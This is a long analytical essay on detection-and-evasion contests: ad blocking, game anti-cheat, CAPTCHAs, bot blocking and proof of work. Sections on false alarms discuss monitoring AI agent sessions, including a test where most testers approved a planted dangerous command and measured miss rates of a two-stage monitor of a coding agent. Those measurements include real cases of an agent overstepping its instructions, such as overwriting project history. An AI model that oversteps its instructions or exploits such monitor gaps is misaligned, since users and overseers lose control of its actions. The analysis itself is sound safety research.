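Evaders eventually beat most of the detectors in these contests, so a detector's value depends on how long it works between failures and how quickly its owner repairs it.

### How much of the time a detector is down

Suppose a detector works for E days before somebody beats it, and its owner then takes D days to get it working again. D is the exposure window. Each cycle lasts E + D days, so the share of the time that the detector is down is

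D / (E + D)

A detector that lasts 60 days and takes 30 to repair is down 33% of the time. If evaders learn to beat it in 5 days and repairs still take 30, it is down 86% of the time. If the owner cuts the repair time to one day, it is down 17% of the time, less than at the start, even though it lasts only a twelfth as long.

Only the ratio of E to D matters, so repairing a detector twice as fast helps as much as making it last twice as long. The owner usually has more control over how fast the detector is repaired than over how long it lasts.

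The most important assumption is that D starts when the first evader gets through, not when the owner finds out. A team that hears about each problem after 29 days and fixes it within a day has a D of 30.

The formula also treats a detector as either working or broken, but many fail gradually. For example, EasyList's rules lose about 0.2 percentage points of their matches a day, according to Drazner and colleagues.

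Finally, the formula counts every day equally, but in the phishing attack that Facebook's engineers graphed, later hours did more harm than earlier ones because each stolen account helped to steal more. Stein and colleagues therefore argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They prefer a detector with a 2% false alarm rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. For those numbers of users, the rates would mean 20 false alarms today or 1,000 tomorrow.

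### The four contests on one scale

YouTube and ad blockers respond to each other within hours. In October 2023, YouTube was changing its script for detecting ad blockers twice a day, according to a Reddit note quoted in SlashGear's *YouTube Kicks Off Global Crackdown On Ad Blockers*. Each change made the detector work again, until an update to uBlock Origin's filters broke it. If uBlock Origin's volunteers had needed three hours for each update, the detector would have worked for three hours out of every twelve. The actual delay is unknown, but Engadget's *Inside the 'arms race' between YouTube and ad blockers* cites a warning that users might still see YouTube's messages for "brief periods of time".

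Anti-cheat methods have lasted from days to years. Some cheat programs contact a server to confirm that the customer has paid. In 2014 Valve, the company behind Counter-Strike and Dota 2, began looking for traces of that contact on the computers of players it already suspected. Game Developer reports that cheat developers got around this check in 13 days. By then Valve had used it to identify 570 cheaters, according to Techdirt's *Valve*.

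Riot's 2018 encryption of the League of Legends program lasted longer. In */dev*, a series of posts on Riot's website, Koskinas (mirageofpenguins) says the team expected cheat developers to need six months to get their most popular tools working again, but it took them about 85 days.

| Contest | What took the time | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot detection (closest case) | Facebook noticed a phishing attack | Until the eighth hour | Stein and colleagues |
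| Ad blocking | YouTube changed its detection script | About 12 hours | SlashGear |
| Ad blocking | EasyList's editors dealt with a reported ad | 6 days on average | Alrizah and colleagues |
| Anti-cheat | Cheat developers got round Valve's check | 13 days | Game Developer |
| Anti-cheat | Cheat developers got round Riot's encryption | About 85 days | mirageofpenguins |
| CAPTCHA tests | Researchers beat Yahoo's first test | Just under 2 years | Mori and Malik |
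| CAPTCHA tests | Yahoo introduced a replacement | Almost 2 more years | Chellapilla and Simard |

The times are only roughly comparable, because some measure how long a detector lasted and others how long one side took to respond, and the CAPTCHA dates come from researchers, not spammers. Still, if Yahoo changed nothing else in the meantime, its slow repair left its test broken for about half of those four years.

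### What decides how long a detector lasts

An evader who learns immediately that an attempt has failed can try again right away. If each change to a cheat has a 1 in 20 chance of getting past the detector, success takes 20 tries on average. Those 20 tries would last less than a day at one an hour, but about nine months if each result took two weeks to arrive.

This is why game companies do not block every cheat they recognise. Koskinas explains in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that an immediate block lets a cheater compare different versions of a cheat until one works. Facebook also hid its responses. Someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not.

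An evader with several accounts can get around a delay by testing different changes at the same time. In the example above, 20 accounts would give the evader a 64% chance of finding a working change within the first two weeks. Accounts can be very cheap. In 2024 a League of Legends account ready for ranked play cost about $1.99, according to mirageofpenguins in */dev*, so 20 would have cost about $40.

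Making accounts scarcer makes a detector last longer. After Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends in 2024, it removed 3.5 million accounts that bots had prepared for sale. South Korea requires a national identity number for gaming, so a banned cheater there needs another identity as well as another account, which Koskinas says keeps cheaters out for longer.

Evaders who share their results can learn as much as a single evader with many accounts. During 2023 Riot hid traps in League of Legends that revealed cheating software. According to mirageofpenguins, each trap could be used for bans only once, because cheaters would examine the bans together and soon find it. Cheat sellers spread knowledge even more efficiently, because a developer who beats the detector once can supply every customer.

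The detector's owner can also choose evidence that is hard for attackers to change. Attackers on Facebook could reword a message with almost no effort, so Stein and colleagues preferred evidence from IP addresses, which forced attackers to find other people's computers to send from.

### What decides how long a repair takes

The owner first has to notice the failure. Most published response times leave out how long this takes, but Riot tries to estimate it afterwards. When Riot adds a new method of detecting a cheat, it looks at the accounts and computers that the method identifies for the first time and uses the oldest to date the cheat's arrival. mirageofpenguins, in */dev*, calls the resulting estimate "time to detection". The measure is sensible, but it cannot include cheats that Riot has never found.

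Somebody then has to work out what went wrong. When EasyList's editors reported a missed ad, the fix took 0.52 days on average, compared with 9.31 days for reports from new forum members. Editors can often write the fix themselves, but the quality of the reports also matters. Alrizah and colleagues found that 63% of the missed-ad reports that editors rejected lacked enough detail, and another 8% came from people whose computers had malware that inserted the ads.

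Diagnosis is even harder when the evader behaves differently for different users. eyeo's *The mystery of how intrusive YouTube ads are evading ad blockers* describes a period when YouTube's ads got past all the blockers. YouTube seemed to be testing different versions of its site on different viewers, and the blockers' developers could not tell at first whether it was evading their software on purpose.

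Testing a repair takes time too, and skipping the tests can be dangerous for software in the kernel. Many antivirus drivers load new instructions when the computer starts. This speeds up the response to new threats, but a faulty file can stop the computer from starting, as one from CrowdStrike did in 2024. Riot's driver accepts new instructions only while someone is playing and does not keep them for the next start.

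The repair also has to reach users. With EasyList's old four-day update cycle, a finished rule took an average of about two days to arrive. Adblock Plus later switched to daily copies, which cut the average to about half a day. uBlock Origin began sending only the changes to its lists in version 1.54.0, which Softpedia's *What's new in uBlock Origin 1.57.2* dates to November 2023. According to the developer's notes on NewReleases, this made for a "much shorter update period".

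Riot's old anti-cheat system for League of Legends had to wait for game updates. Its replacement, Vanguard, does not, which is partly why the number of games a cheater could play before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10.

Cheating can rise quickly when a company stops updating its defenses. Riot releases no updates during its winter holidays. At the end of 2024, the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater rose almost exactly as the break began, and it briefly reached 10% in Brazil. After Riot's staff returned in January, the global share fell back below 1%.

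This is about the closest thing to an experiment in the public record, since Riot stopped work for a scheduled break and not in response to cheaters. But repair time was not the only influence, because the break applied everywhere and Brazil was hit much harder than other regions. Koskinas attributes this to the popularity of pixelbots in Brazil, which are cheap and spread quickly.

### Delayed bans

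Valve has long delayed its bans by a random number of days or weeks, as gHacks' *Steam's VAC protection now scans and transfers your DNS cache* explains. Players call it a ban wave when many bans arrive together. The delay makes it hard for a cheater who has used several versions of a cheat over several days to tell which one Valve detected, or when.

In 2019, Riot delayed bans more selectively in League of Legends. It first banned the cheaters other players were most likely to notice, and banned the rest after a random delay. mirageofpenguins describes this as a way to slow the arms race while Riot built Vanguard.

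In early 2020 fewer than 0.25% of ranked games had a cheater, but the rate rose above 1% later that year and stayed there until Vanguard arrived in 2024. The delays gave Riot some time at best, though these figures do not isolate their effect because Riot had moved much of its effort to Vanguard.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much delaying bans must slow a cheat's developer to be worthwhile. Suppose a company takes 5 days to detect a new cheat, and the developer takes 10 days to evade the detector once bans begin. With immediate bans, the cheat works a third of the time. If the company waits another 10 days before banning, the cheat works for 15 days in each cycle instead of 5. To keep the share at a third, the delay would have to make the developer take 30 days to recover instead of 10.

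That is a demanding requirement, but the calculation leaves out some benefits of delay. A later ban wave catches more of a seller's customers at once, which hurts the seller's reputation. The company also uses up its detection ideas more slowly. Koskinas says that Riot would otherwise "quickly run out of tricks".

Delays in banning cheaters hurt honest players. In 2024, the median Valorant cheater completed six games before a ban, facing five opponents in each, or 30 in total. In League of Legends, most of the remaining delay was deliberate. In 2025 Riot planned to start giving back the ranking points that players had lost to cheaters. Returning the points makes a delay less unfair, but players still have to sit through games against cheaters.

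Fast bans cause a different problem. Cheaters who expect to lose their accounts within a few games may stop trying to look honest and instead cheat as blatantly as they can, which Koskinas calls "ragehacking".

### The Dota 2 trap

In February 2023 Valve permanently banned more than 40,000 Dota 2 accounts in one day. The cheats could read information that the game normally hid from players. Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released an update containing data that the game would never read but the cheats could. Game Developer reports that every banned account had read that data, which gave Valve "extremely high confidence" in the bans.

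A trap like this avoids the usual problem of telling a cheater from a very good player, because honest play should never touch the hidden data, no matter how accurate or fast the player is. Valve also fixed the flaw that had made the cheats possible, so cheat developers could not carry on as before just by avoiding the trap.

Setting the trap meant leaving cheaters in the game somewhat longer. Valve's announcement, quoted in Inquirer Esports' *Valve bans over 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023), refers to cheating "over the last few weeks". It is unclear how much of that time Valve spent waiting for the trap to catch accounts and how much had passed before it understood the cheats. An immediate fix would have protected honest players sooner but left most of those 40,000 accounts free to try the next cheat.

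Valve usually bans people without an announcement. It made an exception here to warn other players, including professionals, according to GameSpot's *Valve Bans More Than 40,000 Players In Huge Dota 2 Cheater Purge*. Cheat developers also learned from the announcement to look for similar traps. The number of bans shows that the trap worked well once, but not how much cheating there was a few months later.

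Traps can also measure cheating that the main detector misses. Riot used hidden checks in League of Legends to help estimate that as many as 1 in 15 games had a cheater or a bot, and 1 in 5 in some regions. A company can keep a trap secret for longer if it counts the cheaters it catches without banning them.

### Secrecy and open filter lists

Riot hides as much as it can about how Vanguard works. mirageofpenguins argues that an open-source anti-cheat program would be "totally useless", because cheaters would learn its methods faster than Riot could invent new ones. But secrecy also means that players cannot check why they lost an account. Fenwick's *AI moderation and anti-cheat systems could become next wave games litigation* warns that bans can then seem arbitrary, especially to people who earn money from their accounts.

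EasyList publishes every rule, and its 27 editors could draw on reports of missed ads from 4,552 people, covering 12,866 websites over nine years. The Vanguard team was about the same size in 2024. Players could report suspicious opponents, but they could not inspect a failed detection method or suggest a better one.

Other developers can also reuse open lists. Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports that in July 2026 DuckDuckGo used uBlock Origin's lists to block YouTube ads in its own browser. When one group of volunteers fixes a list, the fix can now help people who have never installed uBlock Origin.

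But publishers can read the same rules. Alrizah and colleagues found 311 websites that had changed the labels on their ads after EasyList blocked them, and 88% were customers of one advertising network, Yavli. EasyList's editors took 10.3 days on average to catch up.

Exceptions were even more useful to publishers, because they showed what the blocker would let through. In January 2014 EasyList added an exception for one website, and in November 2016 its editors discovered that another website was using the exception to show ads. Nobody knows when the second website started doing this, so it could have gone unnoticed for almost three years.

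Even news of a repair can help the other side. In December 2023 volunteers ran a website that showed whether uBlock Origin had caught up with YouTube's latest script, according to Boing Boing's *Site tracks whether uBlock Origin currently bypasses YouTube's anti-adblocking shenanigans* (2023). Users could check it to see when to expect a fix, but anyone at YouTube could also use it to see when the script needed changing again.

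An ad blocker probably gains more from openness than it loses, since publishers could test ads against their own copy of the blocker even if its rules were secret. Secrecy helps more when the detector runs on a server and the evader sees only the result. Partly for this reason, Riot has moved more of Vanguard's checks to its servers. It can also send different checks to players it considers riskier. Code on the player's machine is harder to keep secret, and Riot's encryption lasted less than half as long as it expected.

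## False alarms and the limits they set

Making a detector stricter catches more evaders but also flags more legitimate users. Because legitimate users usually far outnumber evaders, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can produce many more false alerts than correct ones.

### Ten million sessions

Suppose a company runs 10 million AI agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 of the harmful sessions but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is correct, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

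The table shows what happens if the company lowers the false alarm rate and still catches 95 harmful sessions. The last column assumes the company runs 10 million sessions a day and that a reviewer works eight hours a day and spends 10 minutes on each alert.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | 210 |
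| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% | 23 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 4 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, each reviewer would read 48 alerts a day and see a real one about every two days. At 0.001%, about half of the alerts would be real.

Suppose the company instead makes the monitor stricter, so that it catches 99 of the 100 harmful sessions but its false alarm rate rises to 1%. The company would catch four more harmful sessions but receive about 90,000 more false alerts, or 22,500 for each additional harmful session caught.

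A company often has to start from the number of alerts its staff can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that this capacity limits how high a monitor's false alarm rate can be. A team that can read 1,000 alerts per 10 million sessions needs a rate below about 0.01%. Raising the threshold may not bring the rate down that far. If a monitor gives its highest score to one in every thousand harmless sessions, its false alarm rate cannot go below 0.1% unless it flags nothing.

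A monitor that judges each action separately needs an even lower false alarm rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Even at 0.1%, a session with 100 harmless actions would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

The table also assumes that reviewers recognise a real case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this assumption in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for their approval before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

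The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less at stake than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement. But real users approved 97% of such requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. If the reviewers in the example did no better than the testers, they would stop about 13 of the 95 harmful sessions that the monitor correctly flagged.

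### Who bears the cost on the web

In early 2026, Gundelach and colleagues sent automated browsers to the 10,000 most popular websites in four configurations, making 40,000 page visits. Of these websites, 15.2% blocked headless Chromium, and between 6.8% and 7.2% blocked each of the other three configurations. The researchers attribute the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the blocked websites. The rest may have had other reasons, such as restrictions on visitors from certain countries.

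The blocked visitors were programs, so these blocks were not strictly false alarms. But researchers use the same tools to study web privacy and security, and many website owners would probably allow this research if asked. Most of the websites that refused only headless Chromium did so because it identified itself as headless. A bot operator trying to evade detection would hide that, so the extra blocks mainly affected programs that did not disguise themselves.

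Blocking rates also differed by hosting provider. Among websites hosted by Cloudflare, 37.0% blocked at least one configuration, compared with 5.1% of those hosted by Google. A study of online tracking would therefore lose a much larger share of Cloudflare's customers than of Google's, and a larger sample would have the same bias. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 studies that had used automated browsers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking.

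CAPTCHAs take time from everyone who sees them. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) timed 1,400 people on tests of kinds used by popular websites. Ticking reCAPTCHA's box took 3 to 5 seconds, its photo tests took 15 to 26, and the puzzles from hCaptcha, a rival service, took 18 to 32. Times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

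The study also found that a stricter detector sent more real people on to the photographs, from about 15% of participants on reCAPTCHA's easiest setting to 29% on the most secure. The study did not measure how many more bots the stricter setting would have stopped. The photographs were a poor second test, since people got them right 81% of the time and a program from an earlier study got 85% right. At those rates, requiring more correct answers would shut out people faster than it shut out the program.

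In a follow-up, 30% of 574 paid participants left before finishing. Those who thought they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop could not use the 30% as a forecast, because shoppers have different reasons to stay or leave, but it would lose a sale each time a shopper left.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, put reCAPTCHA v2 on a real account page at their university for 13 months and recorded more than 3,600 users. In a later survey, 40% found the photographs annoying, compared with less than 10% for the tick box. The researchers estimate that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2. The figure is rough because it assumes that the number of daily users has stayed at its 2010 level of 100 million. The estimate averages less than six seconds per test, which helps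 explain why website owners tolerate tests that take up so much time in total.

### Hiding among customers

Suppose an online shop earns an average of $2 from a human visit and loses 10 cents to a bot. If a visitor is 95% likely to be a bot, blocking that visitor saves the shop 9.5 cents on average but costs it 10 cents in lost sales. So the shop should block only visitors who are more likely than that to be bots. An evader can therefore avoid being blocked by resembling a group of visitors in which only about one in twenty is a real customer, even if it doesn't look like a typical human.

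The more a defender stands to lose by turning away legitimate users, the more evasion it has to tolerate. Blocking an internet address is especially risky because many people may share it. Internet providers that are short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, often without the customers knowing. This is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, because North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago.

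In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's bot detection treated these shared addresses fairly. It classified a median of 4.8% of their requests as coming from bots, compared with 4.7% for other addresses. But Cloudflare's customers, who write their own rules, limited the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often as for others. They were probably reacting to the volume of traffic, which is higher when a thousand people use one address.

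### The Counter-Strike 2 bans

In October 2023 the chip maker AMD released a graphics driver with Anti-Lag+, a feature that shortens the delay between a player's input and the picture on the screen. In Counter-Strike 2 the driver did this by altering how the game's code ran, and Valve's anti-cheat system, VAC, banned players who had switched the feature on. On October 13 Valve warned that "any tampering with CS code will result in a VAC ban" (PC Gamer, *Valve warns Counter-Strike 2 players*). AMD withdrew the feature, and on October 19 Valve added a check for the driver and began reversing the bans. TechSpot reports that the feature also led to bans in Warzone and Apex Legends.

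VAC correctly detected that something had altered the game, but this did not mean the player was cheating. *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?* from csdb.gg explains that Counter-Strike 2 normally blocks other software from interacting with it, so that nobody can alter the game by accident. Tampering is therefore usually good evidence of cheating. But AMD's driver altered the game for people who had only changed a graphics setting, and raising the detector's threshold would not have separated them from cheaters who altered it in the same way.

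Valve admitted to more false bans in December 2023, December 2025 and January 2026. It said the last two cases affected a "small number" of players, but it does not publish its total bans or its false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how common such mistakes are.

People can also cause false bans deliberately. In 2024 a hacker exploited Call of Duty's anti-cheat system to get innocent players banned. The publisher, Activision, said this affected a small number of accounts, while the hacker claimed "thousands upon thousands", according to PC Gamer's *'I had my fun' says hacker*. Similarly, bots clicked on competitors' ads to get them thrown out of Google's advertising system. A detector that punishes people more readily is more useful to someone who can trigger it against others.

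### Milder penalties

A defender can act on weaker evidence if a mistake does less harm. Suppose the shop gives suspicious visitors a quick test instead of blocking them, and the test stops every bot but drives away 1% of people. A mistake now costs the shop 2 cents on average instead of $2, so it can test anyone who is more than about 17% likely to be a bot. If the test stops only some bots, as happens when photographs are the second step, the shop loses much of this advantage.

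In Counter-Strike 2, Valve disconnects players whose behaviour looks irregular and keeps them out of the game for at least a day. An innocent player loses far less from this than from a permanent ban, although Valve gives the same penalty to anyone in the player's group. In the previous version, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, Valve also matched distrusted players with one another. Complaints about cheating fell, according to Harvard D3's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*. But an honest player with a low trust score would meet more cheaters and might never find out why.

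Claude Code now uses a mild penalty too. In its "auto mode", a language model, rather than the user, checks risky actions. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually either finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user. A single false alarm therefore tends to cause one extra attempt or one question. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

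However, false alarms that do little harm are easy to overlook. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the checks work. In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, false alarms alone would cause at least one block in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

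### A closer look at flagged cases

An owner can also run a light first check on everything and a more resource-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. In the example with 10 million sessions, suppose the second check dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. Reviewers then receive about 100 false alerts and 86 real ones, which is a manageable number. But the miss rate rises from 5% to about 14%, because the second check dismisses some real alerts and cannot recover the cases the first one missed.

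Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measurements for a system of this kind. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons about each action the first stage flags.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
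| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the miss rate more than doubled. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

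Valve used people for its second check in Global Offensive. VACnet, a neural network, examined how players aimed across 140 shots and sent likely cheaters to a jury of other players, who watched a recording and gave a verdict. In 2018, jurors convicted in 80% to 95% of the cases VACnet chose, compared with 15% to 30% of cases reported by players, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. The same amount of jury time therefore led to about three to six times as many convictions.

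The conviction rate does not show how many cheaters VACnet missed. Valve had also trained VACnet to predict the jurors' verdicts, so if the jurors often made a particular mistake, VACnet could learn to send them more cases where they were likely to make it. After VACnet learned to recognise a new cheat, the conviction rate could approach 100%, but only until cheaters adapted.

Valve limited this review in Counter-Strike 2 to "trusted partners" in April 2024. In August 2026 it let a small number of ordinary players take part again, but their verdicts now train VACnet and do not directly affect the suspect (Понікарчик, 2026, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*). The reviews may make VACnet more accurate, but they no longer protect the player under review.

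### Appeals

Appeals don't slow the detector down, because they come after the penalty, but they work only if somebody is willing to reconsider the case. PCGamesN's *CS2 players beware, new AMD feature "will result in a VAC ban"* reports that Valve calls its bans "non-negotiable" and says its support staff cannot remove them. The same policy says that updating a graphics driver should not lead to a ban, but this did little to help AMD's customers until Valve itself had found the cause.

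Every correction Valve announced involved a fault that affected several players. In December 2025, VAC banned the professional player Ben "HAMBOOGA" Wetrich, and Valve restored the account about four days later. By then someone on Reddit had shown how to reproduce the false ban, according to Dust2.us' *HAMBOOGA unbanned after Valve addresses false bans in update*.

Cheaters claim to be innocent too, so Valve can learn very little from one player's complaint. Even after dozens of players complained within hours of an update in January 2026, PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) initially left open whether Valve had made a mistake or had become better at catching cheaters. A player whose unusual computer triggered an isolated false ban would have no similar complaints to point to.

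## Defences that do not depend on spotting the evader

A game server that never sends a player's computer the positions of hidden opponents doesn't have to identify who is using a wallhack, so this defence cannot get the wrong player banned. Websites have also tried to avoid relying on detection by asking visitors to prove who they are or by making each visit cost something. Some companies have gone to court instead. Most of these measures still need some detection.

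### Data that the player never receives

Since its release in 2020, Riot's Valorant has withheld the positions of opponents a player can't see, through a system Riot calls Fog of War. According to Chamberlain, who led the game's anti-cheat work, the server sends updates 128 times a second, and before each one it checks whether the player could see each opponent. If not, it sends nothing about that opponent's movements, so a wallhack has nothing to show.

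Chamberlain's prototype drew one straight line from the player's viewpoint to the middle of the opponent, so an opponent with only a shoulder sticking out from behind a door stayed invisible. Drawing ten lines to different parts of the opponent worked better but took too long, because a ten-player match needed more than 350 checks per update. Those checks doubled the server's work on each update, which would have cut its rate to 64 updates a second.

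The final version divides the map into small blocks and lists in advance which blocks are visible from which others, so the server only has to look up the answer. This takes less than 2% of the server's time, and Chamberlain says the server runs faster overall because it sends fewer messages.

An opponent has to appear on the screen the instant they come round a corner, but messages take time to arrive, so the server has to send the position slightly early. If an opponent runs at 5 metres a second and the server looks ahead by a fifth of a second, a wallhack can show them up to a metre before they come into view, which is a useful warning in a shooting game. Riot could reduce the margin, but players with slow connections would then see opponents appear out of nowhere.

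Withholding data also caused bugs, because Riot's programmers had written parts of the game as if every computer would receive data about every event. A player might come round a corner and see an opponent standing still when the opponent was actually defusing a bomb. Riot wrote a general system to bring a player's computer up to date. Chamberlain says this was possible partly because work on Fog of War began so early. Adding it to a finished game would probably be much harder.

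A fault in the other direction is harder to notice, because honest players do not complain about data they never see. In one case, a character's ability left an inaudible sound playing in a loop, and the server kept sending that character's position longer than it should have. Chamberlain found the bug because he had charted how often the server treated each character as visible.

Chamberlain writes that Fog of War "drastically reduces" the time positions are available, but he gives no figure for this or any fall in cheating. The basic claim is easier to trust than most claims by anti-cheat companies, because a cheat cannot display a position that the player's computer never received. But the server can only withhold what an honest player does not need. It still has to send the positions of opponents in plain view, and an aimbot targets those opponents.

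### Proof of identity

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may copy. *Clear Human Web* (2026) points out that the file is only a request. The paper also says that many publishers want to admit people and the crawlers they have chosen, and to keep out undeclared machines.

A crawler usually declares itself in its user-agent string, the header that names the visitor's software, but any program can copy another's string. A standard in development called Web Bot Auth would make such a declaration hard to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

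A website could then set a limit for one agent and know that an impostor had not used it up. But a valid signature does not establish who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether the website has authorised the request. An agent that misunderstands its instructions and places the wrong order will still sign every request correctly.

An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, do not try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Someone who intercepts a request may be able to reuse its signature until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. By September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had adopted their draft, but it was not yet a standard.

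Other schemes verify the visitor's device. Under Privacy Pass, the visitor presents a token signed by an issuer that the website trusts, and the website can check the token cryptographically without learning who received it. In Apple's Private Access Tokens, which use this design, Apple confirms that the visitor has a genuine Apple device, an outside issuer signs the token, and the website can then let the visitor skip a CAPTCHA. This saves honest people time, but a program can operate a genuine iPhone. An attacker who owns a thousand phones can get tokens for all of them, although limits on tokens per phone would make it expensive to get many.

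*Clear Human Web* proposes that a person vouch for every website visitor, including programs. The person's browser would use up one proof of identity at each website that asked for it, and publishers would have to present the same kind of proof. The proposal cites a European Commission paper that would accept official digital identity data as sufficient proof that a user is human. Requiring these proofs would make new identities scarce, as South Korea's identity numbers do for game accounts. However, a proof would not show that the person was at the keyboard, and people could lend or sell their proofs.

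Game companies ask for proof of what software the player's computer started with. Secure Boot stops a PC from starting with system software that lacks a trusted signature. A TPM is a security chip that can record what loaded at startup and sign the record so that a server can check it. Recent PC versions of Call of Duty and Battlefield 6 require both. These requirements should make it much harder to load a cheat before Windows, but they do little against a pixelbot that runs on a second computer.

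Publishers' own counts of blocked cheaters are weak evidence of how well this works, for the same reasons that ban counts are. It also burdens honest players, since someone with an older PC may have to change its settings or replace it.

These proofs are all forms of attestation, in which a website or game relies on a statement from trusted hardware or a trusted party. The website no longer has to judge a device itself, but it must trust the issuer to judge correctly and to keep its signing keys safe. The issuer also gains power over who can take part. For example, Apple decides which devices count as genuine, and a visitor whom Apple wrongly refuses cannot fix this by appealing to the website.

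Something can also be unsafe even when an attestation correctly identifies its maker. Cheats, for example, have entered the Windows kernel through flawed signed drivers.

### Raising the price of a visit

A website can also require visitors' computers to do some work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes proof of work, in which a visitor's computer has to solve a problem that takes some computation to solve but very little to check. One solution takes a trivial amount of computing time, but someone sending a million spam messages would need a million solutions.

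In January 2025, after Amazon's crawler had overloaded Xe Iaso's server, Iaso released Anubis, a free program that puts such a problem in front of a website. Anubis sends the browser a random number. The browser has to find a second number so that a hash of the two starts with a certain number of zeros, which it can do only by guessing. Each extra zero multiplies the average number of guesses by 16, so five zeros take about a million. An ordinary browser can make that many in seconds, but six zeros may take it several minutes.

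Open-source projects adopted Anubis quickly. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, found that only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2%) passed the challenge, according to Slashdot. Most of the rest probably came from bots, although some may have come from people who gave up or had switched off JavaScript, which Anubis needs. When monsieuricon announced that the Linux kernel's websites would require proof of work, someone replied that the work would be small for each user but substantial for scrapers making hundreds of thousands of requests.

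That explanation is probably wrong. After a visitor solves the problem, Anubis stores a cookie that stays valid for a period the website chooses, so a crawler can solve one problem and then copy thousands of pages. If each solution took a full second of server time at 5 cents an hour, a crawler could get into a million websites for about $14. Ormandy estimated in *Anubis* that the cost would not reach one cent a month until several million websites used the program. A person with an old phone may have to wait much longer than a crawler that runs an efficient solver on a server.

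Iaso gives a better explanation for the early results in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*. The most common AI scrapers could not run JavaScript, so they could not attempt the problem. Anubis therefore worked mainly as a detector of simple bots, and the amount of computation it required hardly mattered.

Corbet, of the Linux news site LWN, was not very tempted to use a system like Anubis, partly because its advantage would last only until the scrapers' operators added the ability to solve its challenges. In August 2025, about seven months after Anubis came out, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to do so. Codeberg still praised Anubis for having worked for many months. That November, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, called the situation an arms race but said that Anubis was still taking a lot of load off attacked servers, so many crawlers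 evidently still could not solve the challenges.

The next version of Anubis was to include a problem that needs a lot of memory as well as processing, which should make specialised hardware less useful to a crawler. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso describes a year of work and five rounds of proposed changes. Each solution will take more computing resources, but the cookie still lets a crawler use one solution for many pages.

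A rate limit caps the number of pages a visitor can request in a given time, but the website has to know which requests come from the same visitor. Cea (2025), in *HELP*, describes scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers and arrive from thousands of internet addresses at once. If a website allowed 60 pages an hour per address, a scraper with 5,000 addresses could copy 300,000 pages an hour. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop a school or an office where many people share one address. Some administrators have resorted to much cruder measures. According to Slashdot, Fedora's Pagure, an open-source project, blocked all traffic from Brazil.

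Charging crawlers earns the website's owner money, whereas proof of work only wastes electricity. *Clear Human Web* supports the case for payment by citing figures showing that some AI crawlers fetch hundreds of thousands of pages for every visitor they send back. But a website can't bill a crawler that passes for a person, so payment works best with operators who already identify themselves.

### Suing cheat sellers and AI companies

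A lawsuit can reach the company behind the software even if the software is hard to detect. Game companies have won such lawsuits, but the sellers Bungie sued over Destiny 2 cheats kept selling cheats for other games.

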